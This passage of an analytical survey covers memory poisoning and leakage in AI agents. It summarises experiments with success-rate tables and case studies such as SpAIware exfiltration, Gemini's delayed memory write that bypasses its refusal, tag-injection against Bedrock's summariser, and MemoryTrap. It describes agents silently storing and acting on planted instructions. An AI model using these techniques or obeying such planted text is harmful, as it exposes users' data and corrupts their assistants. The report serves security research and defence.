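| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 | 80 |

The range in the paper's abstract, 60% to 89%, is the one in the last column, which excludes attacks that failed at an earlier stage. When all attacks are counted, those on actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. For memories about preferences, beliefs and the assistant's manner, the range was 41% to 74%.

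The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why the stages need separate figures. It stored almost none of the memories about actions, but it acted on 60% of those it later retrieved. Its protection is almost entirely at the write stage, so it would have little defense against a false memory that got in by another route.

Requests on unrelated subjects rarely set off the attack. The assistants retrieved the memories about actions in 13% to 18% of these cases, and at most 5% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish.

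The software around the model also affects the rates. GPT-5.5 stored almost every false memory about preferences and beliefs when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way ChatGPT does, but fewer when they imitated Claude or Gemini. To test real products, the researchers took 25 attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them by hand on the companies' websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the 25 false memories, and Kimi stored 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had worked before, these numbers don't measure how often an arbitrary attack would succeed, and they cover only whether the false memories were stored.

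### One email

A personal agent that checks its owner's inbox will read mail from anyone who has the address. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited their attacker to sending one email, with no way to see how the agent responded. They trained a language model to write these emails using a simulated agent, and named the result MemGhost.

They also set a stricter standard for success. The agent has to store the false memory, leave it out of its reply to the user, and act on it in a later session. In each test, the agent finds the malicious email among harmless ones in an inbox, and the user later makes a natural request to which the false memory is relevant. The table gives the results in per cent for 56 cases that the researchers hadn't used in training. The GPT, Grok, DeepSeek and MiniMax models ran in OpenClaw, and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's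 developer kit for Claude Code. In all columns but the last, the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, with no user waiting.

| Model | Stored | Kept quiet | Acted on later | All three | All three, with a user waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 71.4 |
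| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4 | 100 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 21.4 |

The rate for acting here is a share of all 56 cases, including those where the model didn't store the false memory. GPT-5.4 stored 54 of the false memories and acted on 49. Attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 did poorly when a user was waiting, because the model tended to describe its own actions at length. It still acted on the false memory in 86% of those cases, so a user who didn't read the descriptions would have been no safer.

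Much of this is due to the wording of the emails. When the email simply asked the agent to save a statement silently, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never complied, but 79% of the attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded. The type of memory mattered less. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the agents' memory files with Mem0, which the agent has to search, the trained emails still succeeded in 86% of cases on both OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes.

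The rates for acting probably overstate how often agents act on false memories in general. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases. They planted each false memory directly in OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. The 87.5% for GPT-5.4 therefore applies to memories that had already worked on the same agent and model. If the discarded cases would all have failed, and the 56 test cases are typical of the 108 kept, the rate for the original 200 would be 108/200 × 87.5%, or about 47%.

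### A week of office work

The agents in the sleeper experiment and MemGhost had little history. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack they call GhostWriter on agents that had first worked through five simulated days of emails, calendar entries and meetings. Some of these events changed earlier ones, for example by extending a deadline. The attacker then sent an email or calendar invitation with a hidden purpose, such as getting the agent to copy an outsider on messages to clients.

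Researchers made 1,600 attempts, running 16 scenarios five times each on every combination of five memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and four models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The agents stored the planted text about 98% of the time. Agents using the GPT and DeepSeek models retrieved it for the later request in about 94% of cases, but the rate was around 60% for some combinations with Gemini and Llama.

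Torres and colleagues report that, after retrieving a poisoned memory, the agents did what the attacker wanted in about 60% of cases on average. The share of all attempts may be lower, perhaps around half. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL with Llama. ExpeL stores past plans as examples, and the models seem to have been less likely to follow an example than a stated fact.

The researchers repeated the test with an ordinary prompt injection from AgentDojo, an older benchmark. The agents stored this text about as often as they stored GhostWriter's, but they acted on it in a later session in at most 17% of cases, mainly because they seldom retrieved it. GhostWriter's attacker had rewritten the planted text to resemble the kind of request that would later trigger it.

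### Stored in 98% of runs, acted on in 5% of tasks

In GhostWriter, the attacker has the later request in mind from the start. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues instead planted a text once and then had the agent do a series of ordinary tasks, most of them unrelated to the attack.

In the test that began with about 48 harmless conversations in memory, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Each sequence had 22 tasks on average, and the planted text was at the end of a tool's output in the first task. The researchers ran each of the 31 sequences with four attack goals, such as sending $10 to the attacker's account or recommending a particular hotel, which made 124 runs for each memory system.

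*MemoryDojo* reports an insertion success rate of 98% and an attack success rate of 8% for A-MEM, which stores each session as a note and links it to related notes. The attack success rate covers only the session in which the agent first reads the planted text. Memory plays no part in that result, because the agent still has the original text in its context. The 8% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent acted on stored text.

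The other columns give the later effect as percentages, which are converted to counts here. A-MEM stored at least part of the planted text in 121 of the 124 runs. The runs included 2,596 tasks after the first one. The agent retrieved some of the planted text in 986 of these later tasks (38%) and carried out the attack in 121 of them (12% of the 986, or 4.7% of all later tasks). Those 121 tasks came from only 39 of the 124 runs (31%).

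Most of the affected runs evidently went wrong more than once, about three times on average. One possible reason is that the agent saves a record of the session after carrying out the attack, and that record may repeat the attacker's instruction. In a simpler test, which started with an empty memory and used tasks from a single area of work, A-MEM retrieved at least one of these later copies in 40% of the tasks where it retrieved any planted text.

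So the search often fails to return the planted text, and when it does return it, the model usually doesn't follow it. This is partly because most tasks give the model no good occasion to do so. For example, an instruction to transfer money is easy to ignore when the user wants to compare rental cars. When Yang and colleagues ran the same sequences without the earlier conversations, the agent with A-MEM carried out the attack in 22% of later tasks in the area that the attack targeted and in 3.5% of tasks elsewhere. It retrieved the planted text in 82% of tasks in the targeted area and 66% of tasks elsewhere.

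This also explains much of the gap between GhostWriter's 60% and *MemoryDojo*'s 5%. Torres and colleagues measured the agent's response to the request the attack was written for, much as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* did with MPBench. Yang and colleagues measured the agent's responses to everything the user asked for afterwards. Figures like GhostWriter's are more useful for judging whether an attacker can redirect a company's next supplier payment, while figures like *MemoryDojo*'s better indicate how much of an agent's daily work one planted text will affect.

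### Does a fuller memory protect the agent?

*MemoryDojo* also allows a direct test of Sunil and colleagues' objection, because it ran the same task sequences with and without the earlier conversations. The table shows both results in per cent, with the empty memory first.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Runs with a later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
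| A-MEM | 97 → 98 | 70 → 38 | 12 → 12 | 47 → 31 |
| Graphiti | 97 → 100 | 13 → 5 | 21 → 29 | 25 → 13 |
| Letta | 97 → 96 | 56 → 8 | 26 → 0 | 38 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 49 → 48 | 38 → 19 | 17 → 13 | 32 → 22 |
| Memora | 98 → 97 | 74 → 44 | 11 → 12 | 60 → 45 |

Sunil and colleagues were right that attacks succeed less often when memory already contains other entries, and this held for every system. The improvement came mostly from retrieval, where the planted text competed with more entries. The planted text was still stored almost as often. Outside Letta, the effect was much weaker than in the hospital experiment. In those other systems, the share of runs with a later attack fell by between a quarter and a half, and in Memora almost half the runs still had one.

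The comparison doesn't fully test the objection, because the earlier conversations in *MemoryDojo* are general chats, on subjects such as which documentary series to watch, and have little to do with the tasks that follow. Unrelated conversations make the planted text harder to find, but they give the model no correct answer to use instead. The hospital agent, by contrast, had two correct records about the patient whose data the attacker wanted to switch.

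Yang and colleagues came closer to this in another *MemoryDojo* test, where they gave the agent tasks from a single area of work and planted the text halfway through, when the memory already contained related sessions. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in 32% of later tasks, compared with 44% when they planted the same text at the start. The share fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0.

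GhostWriter's agents had relevant history as well, including the names and addresses of the user's contacts. The attacks still succeeded, possibly because the attacker's messages look like updates. An agent is supposed to replace a colleague's old address when an email gives a new one. An agent that always preferred the older record would resist the attack but keep writing to outdated addresses.

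The newer work therefore answers much of the objection for personal assistants, at least for memories holding a week of work or a few dozen conversations. None of these experiments used a real person's memory after months of use, and none of the 2026 attacks from outside repeated the test on a memory that several users share. The sleeper documents, MemGhost, GhostWriter and *MemoryDojo* all concern an agent with one user's memory, so their success rates don't show how often poison from one user reaches another. The only evidence on that from these experiments is MINJA's early rates and the small hospital study that cast doubt on them.

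### Results on older models

The hospital study is also the one most affected by the age of its models. It used GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, and a current model might do better or worse on the same records. The explanation based on the search mechanism doesn't depend on the model, because the agent ranks entries by edit distance before passing them to the model. GhostWriter's averages include Llama-3.1-8B too, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

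The sleeper, MemGhost and *MemoryDojo* experiments did not include the newest generation of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The first two used models that were recent at the time, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both companies have since released newer ones. *MemoryDojo*'s main results come from GPT-5.6 Luna.

Comparisons between successive models don't show a steady improvement. MemGhost succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 than against Sonnet 4.5 (48% compared with 71% when a user was waiting). In the sleeper experiment, GPT-5.5 was hardly safer than GPT-5.4. With the memory tool, GPT-5.4 stored 99.4% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs and 97% of those about actions, while GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% and 91.5%.

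In *MemoryDojo*, with A-MEM as the memory and tasks from a single area, the newer model resisted the planted text better at first but carried out the attack more often in later tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed the text in the session where it first read it in 19% of runs, compared with 52% for the older GPT-5.4-mini. Luna then carried out the attack in 44% of later tasks, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4-mini. Part of this reversal may come from the test itself, since Yang and colleagues had refined the planted text against Luna and let Luna reason at greater length. But the reversal would also make sense if developers have taught newer models to distrust instructions in a tool's output but not in their own notes.

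## What has gone wrong in deployed products?

Researchers set up most of the agents in those experiments themselves. Commercial products have failed in similar ways, but nearly all the documented poisoning cases are demonstrations, in which a researcher attacks a product, tells the vendor and then publishes the method. Some of the documented leaks affected real customers and involved no attacker.

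### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was still a new feature, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a website could write to it. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to read a page containing instructions to use its memory tool. ChatGPT then saved an entry that affected later conversations. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a model safety issue and not a security concern.

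In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more damaging version. His Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes how it worked in the macOS app. The planted memory contained instructions for ChatGPT to include an image from the attacker's server in its replies, and to put the user's data into the image's web address. The image could be invisible. To display it, the app requested that address, which sent the data to the attacker. Because ChatGPT loaded the memory into every new conversation, the attacker kept receiving the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers long after the user had left the page.

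Rehberger reported the image trick in April 2023, before ChatGPT had memory. That December, OpenAI introduced a check on whether a web address was safe to display, but the check ran in the software on the user's side, and only the web version had it. The iOS app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI then released macOS and Android apps with the same flaw. The trick had originally let an attacker steal data from one conversation, but once ChatGPT had memory, it exposed all later conversations as well.

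In September 2024, OpenAI changed how the macOS app displayed images (version 1.2024.247), which stopped the app from sending messages out through them. The other part of the fault was in agent memory, and OpenAI did not fix it, so a website or document could still make ChatGPT save a memory.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper whose authors include a contributor from Embrace The Red, lists SpAIware among eleven "real-world attacks" on agents. Rehberger only demonstrated the attack on a real product, and his post names no victim. The paper argues that ChatGPT should have protected its memory from third-party data, because the memory is meant for the user's own preferences. It also criticizes the app's ability to contact any server, even when the user's request did not require it. OpenAI's fix addressed the server problem for images but did not address the memory problem.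 The security company Tenable later found seven more vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, and according to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, attackers could use them to steal private information from users' memories.

### A delayed write to Gemini's memory

Google's Gemini generally refused to use certain sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In the autumn of 2024, Rehberger tried to get around this defence in Gemini Advanced, the only version with memory at the time.

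*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published by Embrace The Red in February 2025, describes a successful attack that delayed Gemini's use of its memory tool until the user replied. The attack used a document about Albert Einstein with an instruction at the top. When the user asked for a summary, Gemini wrote a normal one and added a line at the end saying that if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini should save certain facts about them. Gemini then offered to tell the user more about Einstein. When the user answered, Gemini treated the answer as a request to use the memory tool and saved that the user was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed the earth was flat. Because "no" was one of the trigger words, declining the offer would have had the same effect as accepting it.

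MPBench later tested this method under the name "conditional command insertion". Gemini's original defence depended on when the model used the memory tool, so an attacker could defeat it by delaying the write until the user's next turn. A careful user could have noticed the attack, because the planted line was visible in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it used the tool.

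Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024, more than a year after he had first reported the delayed-tool technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The likelihood rating is understandable, because the user has to open a malicious document and then continue the conversation. Rehberger answered that the impact on an individual could still be significant, and that hidden instructions would become harder to spot as models produced longer replies. Google left open the possibility of a fix, but his post does not mention one.

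Google had responded to earlier attacks on Gemini much as OpenAI responded to SpAIware. As Techzine reports, an attacker could combine a delayed instruction with an image link to steal data. Google restricted how Gemini displayed such links, but once there was no known way to get the data out, it did nothing more about delayed tool use. The attack on Gemini's memory exploited a fault in the rule for writing to memory and didn't need to send data out, so that restriction couldn't stop it.

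A different attack on Gemini stole saved memories without first writing to them. Tenable (2025) describes how text planted in a user's search history could reach the model, because Gemini consulted that history when replying. In the demonstration, the user typed "Hello" and Gemini answered with a "Click here" link. Such a link could send the user's name, location or other saved details to an outside website. Tenable reported this in April 2025, and Google rolled back the vulnerable model. The personal data came from Gemini's saved memories, but the planted text was in the search history, which is persistent memory only in the loose sense that Gemini could load it later.

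### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

ChatGPT and Gemini saved individual facts when the model called a memory tool. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents, instead has a language model summarise each session when it ends, then adds the summary to the agent's instructions the next time the user returns. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, describes an attack on this summary.

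One demonstration used a travel assistant built to book trips and read websites, and a web page listing five American national parks and their nearest airports. The page had instructions hidden below the visible text. In the scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the page's address to the assistant, which reads the page and answers the user's question about parks. The user sees nothing wrong, because the hidden instructions are written for the model that summarises the session and don't affect the current conversation.

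When the session ends, Bedrock puts the whole conversation into the summariser's input, between an opening and a closing tag. The conversation includes the text of the web page, which is the only part an outsider controls. The researchers put a false closing tag in the page, so the model treated the malicious instructions after it as part of its own instructions on how to summarise. They then added a false opening tag and an invented exchange between a user and the assistant that repeated the malicious instructions, which made the model more likely to include them in the summary.

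In later sessions, the agent followed the planted instructions and used its web tool to send the user's conversation history to the attacker's server. A developer can set Bedrock's memory to last up to 365 days, so a user who opened the page once might be affected for months.

The researchers gave each user a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who submitted the link. They also left Amazon's summarising prompt unchanged and did not turn on Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for prompt attacks. Amazon told them that Guardrails would provide effective protection, but the demonstration did not test this. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock itself had no vulnerability and attributed the problem to prompt injection in general. It recommended Guardrails alongside Palo Alto Networks' own security products.

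That conclusion is fair as far as software bugs go, but the attack depended on a design choice. Bedrock's default prompt placed untrusted web page content beside the summariser's instructions and separated the two only with tags that an attacker could copy. The fault was therefore in agent memory, at the step that writes the summary. The researchers named no real victim, and Amazon's remedy was for developers to turn on an existing feature.

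### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

The attacker in these cases had to get a language model to save something, but in the attack on Claude Code that Cisco researchers reported in 2026, an ordinary script wrote directly to the memory files.

A developer asks Claude Code to set up a code repository they have downloaded. Claude Code sees that the project needs some packages and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The packages come through npm, a package manager for JavaScript, which lets a package run its own setup script during installation. Many honest packages do this. In Cisco's demonstration, the script made three changes to the developer's computer:

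- It overwrote the memory file of every Claude Code project.
- It changed the global settings so that a hook ran before each prompt and added the attacker's text to the model's input.
- It added a line to the command-line configuration that turned automatic memory back on at each start, in case the developer had disabled it.

The changes affected every project and survived a restart. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested still put the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt.

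The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key (a password that lets a program use an online service). The poisoned agent recommended putting the key in a source file that would be shared with everyone who had access to the code. It advised against the usual safer methods, offered to create the files and gave no warning.

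After Cisco reported the attack, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. This gave planted text less authority over the model, but scripts could still change the memory files. Anthropic argued that Claude Code fully trusts the computer's user, and therefore any script running as that user. It also argued that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

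There is a good argument for Anthropic's position, because an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer may be able to steal the API keys without waiting for the developer to ask Claude Code where to put them. The attack begins with ordinary malicious code, but agent memory makes its effects last. Someone who removes the malicious package may not think to check the agent's notes, and the agent would keep giving bad advice that seems to come from a tool the developer trusts.

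The name MemoryTrap appears in *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Help Net Security's interview with Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers. OWASP also uses it for the flaw that version 2.1.50 addressed, but Cisco's account doesn't use the name. The interview's introduction presents MemoryTrap as an example of how one poisoned memory can spread between users, whereas Cisco's demonstration shows it spreading between projects and sessions on one computer. Cisco describes the risk that a developer's colleagues might pick up the insecure advice, but neither account records this happening.

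### Advertisements in assistants' memory

The attackers in all these cases were researchers. But Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant preferences in people's assistants, and named the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or a similar link in an email. Clicking either one opens an assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Perplexity or Grok with a prompt already filled in, so the method needs no hidden text on a web page. The prompt asks for the page summary the user wanted and then asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog wanted assistants to remember it as the "go-to source" for cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive prompts contained a whole advertisement, including a list of product features.

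Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. (The report's introduction gives the figures as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) All the companies were genuine businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

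The 50 prompts are attempts, and the report doesn't say how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. It shows an assistant listing a website as a trusted source, but the researchers set up that example themselves using a fictional website. They note that results varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot.

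The harms in Microsoft's report are also hypothetical. They include a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a forgotten click, and a small business that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency. The adversaries in this case are real, but Microsoft names no actual person who received a biased recommendation.

The practice counts as memory poisoning when it works, because the user never knowingly agreed to the entry, though the companies might well describe it as marketing. The fault is in agent memory, which accepts the instruction, and in the feature that lets a link fill in a prompt.

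In this case, unlike the others, the prompt from the link goes into the box where the user would normally type, so even an assistant that carefully tracks who said what would record the instruction as the user's own. Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot include separating user instructions from external content, but that helps only if the assistant knows that the prompt came from a link. Microsoft also filters for known attack patterns, monitors continuously, and provides a settings page where users can see and delete what Copilot remembers.

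### Other people's chat titles in ChatGPT

The best-known leak from an AI product happened before ChatGPT had a memory feature. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in the sidebar. OpenAI took the service offline after receiving reports of the problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles* (2023).

OpenAI later published a technical explanation. The company kept copies of user information in Redis, a data store, so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. Its server communicated with Redis through a pool of shared connections. On each connection, answers came back in the order the requests were sent. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection. The next request on that connection, possibly for a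 different user, could receive it.

Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data, and the second user just saw an error. But when the type matched, the server accepted the answer as valid. The bug was in redis-py, the open-source library that managed the connections. It became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI made a change that caused many more cancelled requests.

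The same bug exposed payment information. For nine hours, some ChatGPT Plus subscribers could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and last four card digits. To see any of this, they had to open a subscription confirmation that OpenAI had emailed to the wrong person, or visit their own subscription page at the wrong moment. OpenAI said that the bug might have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. That is an upper limit, and OpenAI believed that the number whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

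Early statements about the chats slightly understated what may have been exposed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the substance of other people's conversations had not been visible. According to the later account, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time.

The bug therefore showed users' private information to strangers without any attacker. OpenAI and the Redis maintainers patched the library. OpenAI also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it, searched its logs and contacted the people affected. The fault was in an ordinary cache, and the same bug could have occurred in an online shop. The language model neither stored nor revealed the titles.

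### Asana's connection to AI assistants

Asana makes software that companies use to track projects. On 1 May 2025, it released a server that let customers connect AI assistants to their Asana data. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and information. Customers had to opt in to use the server.

A bug in Asana's server could have let users see other companies' data. UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to its customers, says the bug seems to have been there since the first release. Asana discovered it on 4 June and fixed the code. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that the server was offline until 17 June and that Asana reset all connections to it, so customers had to reconnect manually.

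On 16 June, Asana notified every customer that had at least one user of the server. The exposed information could include projects, teams and tasks, but only the types of object that the user had permission to see. Asana said there had been no hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. But Asana asked customers to look through whatever they had accessed in recent weeks and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently couldn't rule out that some had received other companies' information.

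The fault was an access control failure in the code that should have kept customers' data apart. Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Jessica Lyons noted in *The Register*, so little more is known outside the company. The server fetched records from Asana when an assistant requested them, and the accounts of the incident don't mention agent memory. If a connected assistant had saved notes about the wrong company's projects, deleting the records in Asana would not have removed the notes. Nobody reported a memory problem of this kind.

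### Private code that Copilot could still read

Microsoft's Copilot could access code that companies no longer made public, because it could answer questions using copies of web pages kept by Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The security company Lasso (2025) announced the finding in February 2025, and TechRadar and other outlets reported it.

The code came from GitHub, a site where developers store their projects in repositories. Bing had presumably copied these repositories while they were public, and it kept the copies after their owners made them private or deleted them. The public could no longer open the files on GitHub, but Copilot could still retrieve their contents from Bing.

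Lasso extracted 20,580 repositories this way. They belonged to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself, according to Lasso's account in the AI Incident Database. The researchers found more than 300 private keys, access tokens and other secrets. They also found over 100 internal software packages whose names an attacker might use to publish malicious packages.

Lasso told the affected organisations to replace any exposed keys and reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it low severity and considered the caching acceptable. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that by December 2024 Microsoft had stopped showing links to Bing's cached pages in its search results, but that Copilot could still read those pages.

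Microsoft's view has some merit, since anyone could have downloaded the code while it was public, and an owner who had published a key by mistake needed to replace it in any case. But an owner who makes a repository private is also deciding who may read it from then on, and Bing's copies didn't reflect that decision. The leak didn't require an attacker, although an attacker could have used it just as Lasso did. It came from Bing's cache and didn't involve Copilot's memory of its users.

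### Permission to read every agent's memory

A case involving Amazon did concern stored agent memory, although the fault was in an access rule. Bedrock AgentCore is Amazon's platform for building and running agents. Its starter toolkit automatically creates a role, or set of permissions, for each new agent. In April 2026, Ori Hadad of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 showed that these roles were far too broad, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*.

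The permission for memory covered all memory in the customer's AWS account, though it could have been limited to the agent's own. An agent with this role could therefore read and change every other agent's memory in the account, and it could also call any other agent. If a company ran one agent for its personnel department and another to answer customers' questions, an attacker who gained control of the customer-service agent could read the personnel agent's memory or add false entries to it. These permissions apply within one AWS account, so the finding doesn't show that one Amazon customer could read another's memory.

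AWS replied that the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". On that view, the fault would appear in a real product only if a developer had kept the test settings. SecureW2, which reported the research on its blog, names no customer that did so. It says that developers should give each agent only the permissions it needs, and that no single patch would fix the problem.

This case could produce both disclosure and poisoning. Because the permissions came from the account's settings, the memory would have been exposed even if each agent had stored accurate notes and retrieved only the relevant ones.

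### The cases compared

In the table, "simulated" means that researchers played the attacker, and "none named" means that the account of the case identifies no real victim.

| Case | Who wrote the content | Who received it | Attacker | Real party harmed | How it came to light | Fix | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware in ChatGPT, 2024 | A researcher, on a web page | One user's assistant, which sent chats to the attacker | Simulated | None named | Researcher's test | App update stopped the theft; pages could still write memories | Agent memory and image display |
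| Delayed write in Gemini, 2025 | A researcher, in a document | One user's assistant | Simulated | None named | Researcher's test | None recorded | Agent memory |
| Search history in Gemini, 2025 | Researchers, in the user's search history | One user's assistant, which could send saved facts to an outside site | Simulated | None named | Researchers' test | Google rolled back the model | Handling of search history and links |
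| Travel assistant on Bedrock, 2025 | Researchers, on a web page | One user's assistant, which sent chats to the attacker | Simulated | None named | Researchers' test | No change to the platform; Amazon recommended its filter | Agent memory, in the session summary |
| MemoryTrap in Claude Code, 2026 | Researchers, through an installation script | One developer's agent, in every project | Simulated | None named | Researchers' test | Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt | Agent memory files, after malicious code had run |
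| AI recommendation poisoning, 2026 | 31 companies, in links | Assistants of users who clicked; number unknown | Yes, businesses promoting themselves | None named | Review of links in email over 60 days | Filters and other safeguards in Copilot | Agent memory and links that fill in prompts |
| Chat titles in ChatGPT, 2023 | Other users | Strangers using ChatGPT | None | Yes, users whose chat titles others saw; payment data possibly seen too | Reports to OpenAI | Patch, plus a check on who owns the data | Ordinary cache |
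| Asana's MCP server, 2025 | Asana's customers | Possibly other customers | None | Possible exposure; no confirmed viewing | Asana found the bug | Asana corrected the code and reset connections | Access control; exact error not public |
| Private code in Copilot, 2025 | Owners of GitHub repositories | Researchers, and potentially other Copilot users | None needed | Yes, organisations whose code and keys the researchers retrieved | Researchers' test | Microsoft removed cache links from search; Copilot kept access | Search engine's cache |
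| AgentCore permissions, 2026 | Agents in one AWS account, or an attacker controlling one | Other agents in the same account | None needed for the exposure | None named | Researcher's analysis | Developers must narrow the permissions | Access rule for agent memory |

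## Is leakage between users the most common memory failure?

No published study appears to have tested whether leakage between users is the most common way that persistent memory fails in deployed AI agents. A test would require recording the memory failures in a set of real products and sorting leaks and poisonings by the same rules. Some researchers suspect that memory goes wrong more often without an attacker than with one. But that is an opinion, and it includes failures that involve only one user, such as an assistant applying an old preference where it no longer fits.

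Those one-user failures complicate the claim that leakage is the most common memory failure. Everyday errors, such as an assistant giving out a colleague's old phone number, may outnumber leaks and attacks combined. Hardly anyone reports them as incidents, so public evidence only allows a narrower comparison, between leakage and poisoning.

Counting research papers wouldn't help much in finding the most common failure. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of systems in which several agents work together, including how information crosses between "principals". These principals are the agents themselves, so a message between two agents that serve the same person counts as crossing a boundary. Also, the number of papers about an attack depends on what researchers find interesting, which may have little to do with how often the attack happens.

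### Where "57 to 71% of agents" came from

One published figure would strongly support the claim if it were right. In *57-71% of AI agents leak data between users. Here's what to do*, Hughes credits the figure in his title to a June 2026 survey by Mem0, which makes the memory system of the same name. His summary describes it as the share of agent systems that leak memory between users, but a few lines later he describes the same range as the "cross-user memory contamination rate" that Mem0 found in eight systems.

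The share of systems that leaked is different from the rate of contamination, and neither 57% nor 71% can be a share of eight systems. Four leaking systems would be 50%, five would be 62.5%, and six would be 75%.

In a second post, *57-71% of AI Agents Leak Data Between Users. Here's the Fix*, Hughes writes that the survey "measured" contamination across the eight systems, which include Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Bedrock AgentCore. He ends by telling developers they are probably "inside that 57 to 71 percent" if their agents' memory lacks certain controls, which again treats the rate as a share of agents.

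*Memory Mechanisms in Agent Harness*, by AI Architecture Hub, summarises what appears to be the same survey. It covers all eight systems that Hughes names, contains the same criticism of keyword search and recommends Mem0 as the solution. It describes how each system stores and searches its notes, but reports no test of whether one user's data reached another. Several of the systems, including Codex and Hermes, keep their memory in files on the user's own computer, so there may be no other user for the data to leak to.

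The percentages do appear in this summary, but with a third meaning, as the share of contamination between users (57% to 71%) that Mem0 "eliminates" by separating them. That share doesn't measure how common contamination is, because a system could remove 57% of a very rare problem.

The same range appears in *No Attacker Needed*, the study with the miscounted hospital patients, as the rate at which one user's ordinary, well-meant interactions contaminated another user's results. It comes from tests of the hospital agent and the Slack agent in which users shared memory without any protection. Most likely, Mem0's survey quoted this result as an argument for separating users, and people who repeated it lost track of what the researchers had measured. Neither Hughes nor AI Architecture Hub cites the study, so the link is an inference, but both ends of the range match. Mem0 also says in its guide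 to memory benchmarks that none of those it lists fully tests whether a system keeps users apart when many are active at once.

If that is where the figure came from, Hughes misread the study. Its result is still worrying because it suggests that contamination is frequent when people share an unprotected memory. But the researchers didn't measure how many products have such a memory, and they included no poisoning attacks for comparison. Hughes's posts also promote AgentGuard, his own tool for limiting what agents can do, and Mem0 sells the kind of separation between users that the figure makes seem urgent.

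### The Agent Incident Registry

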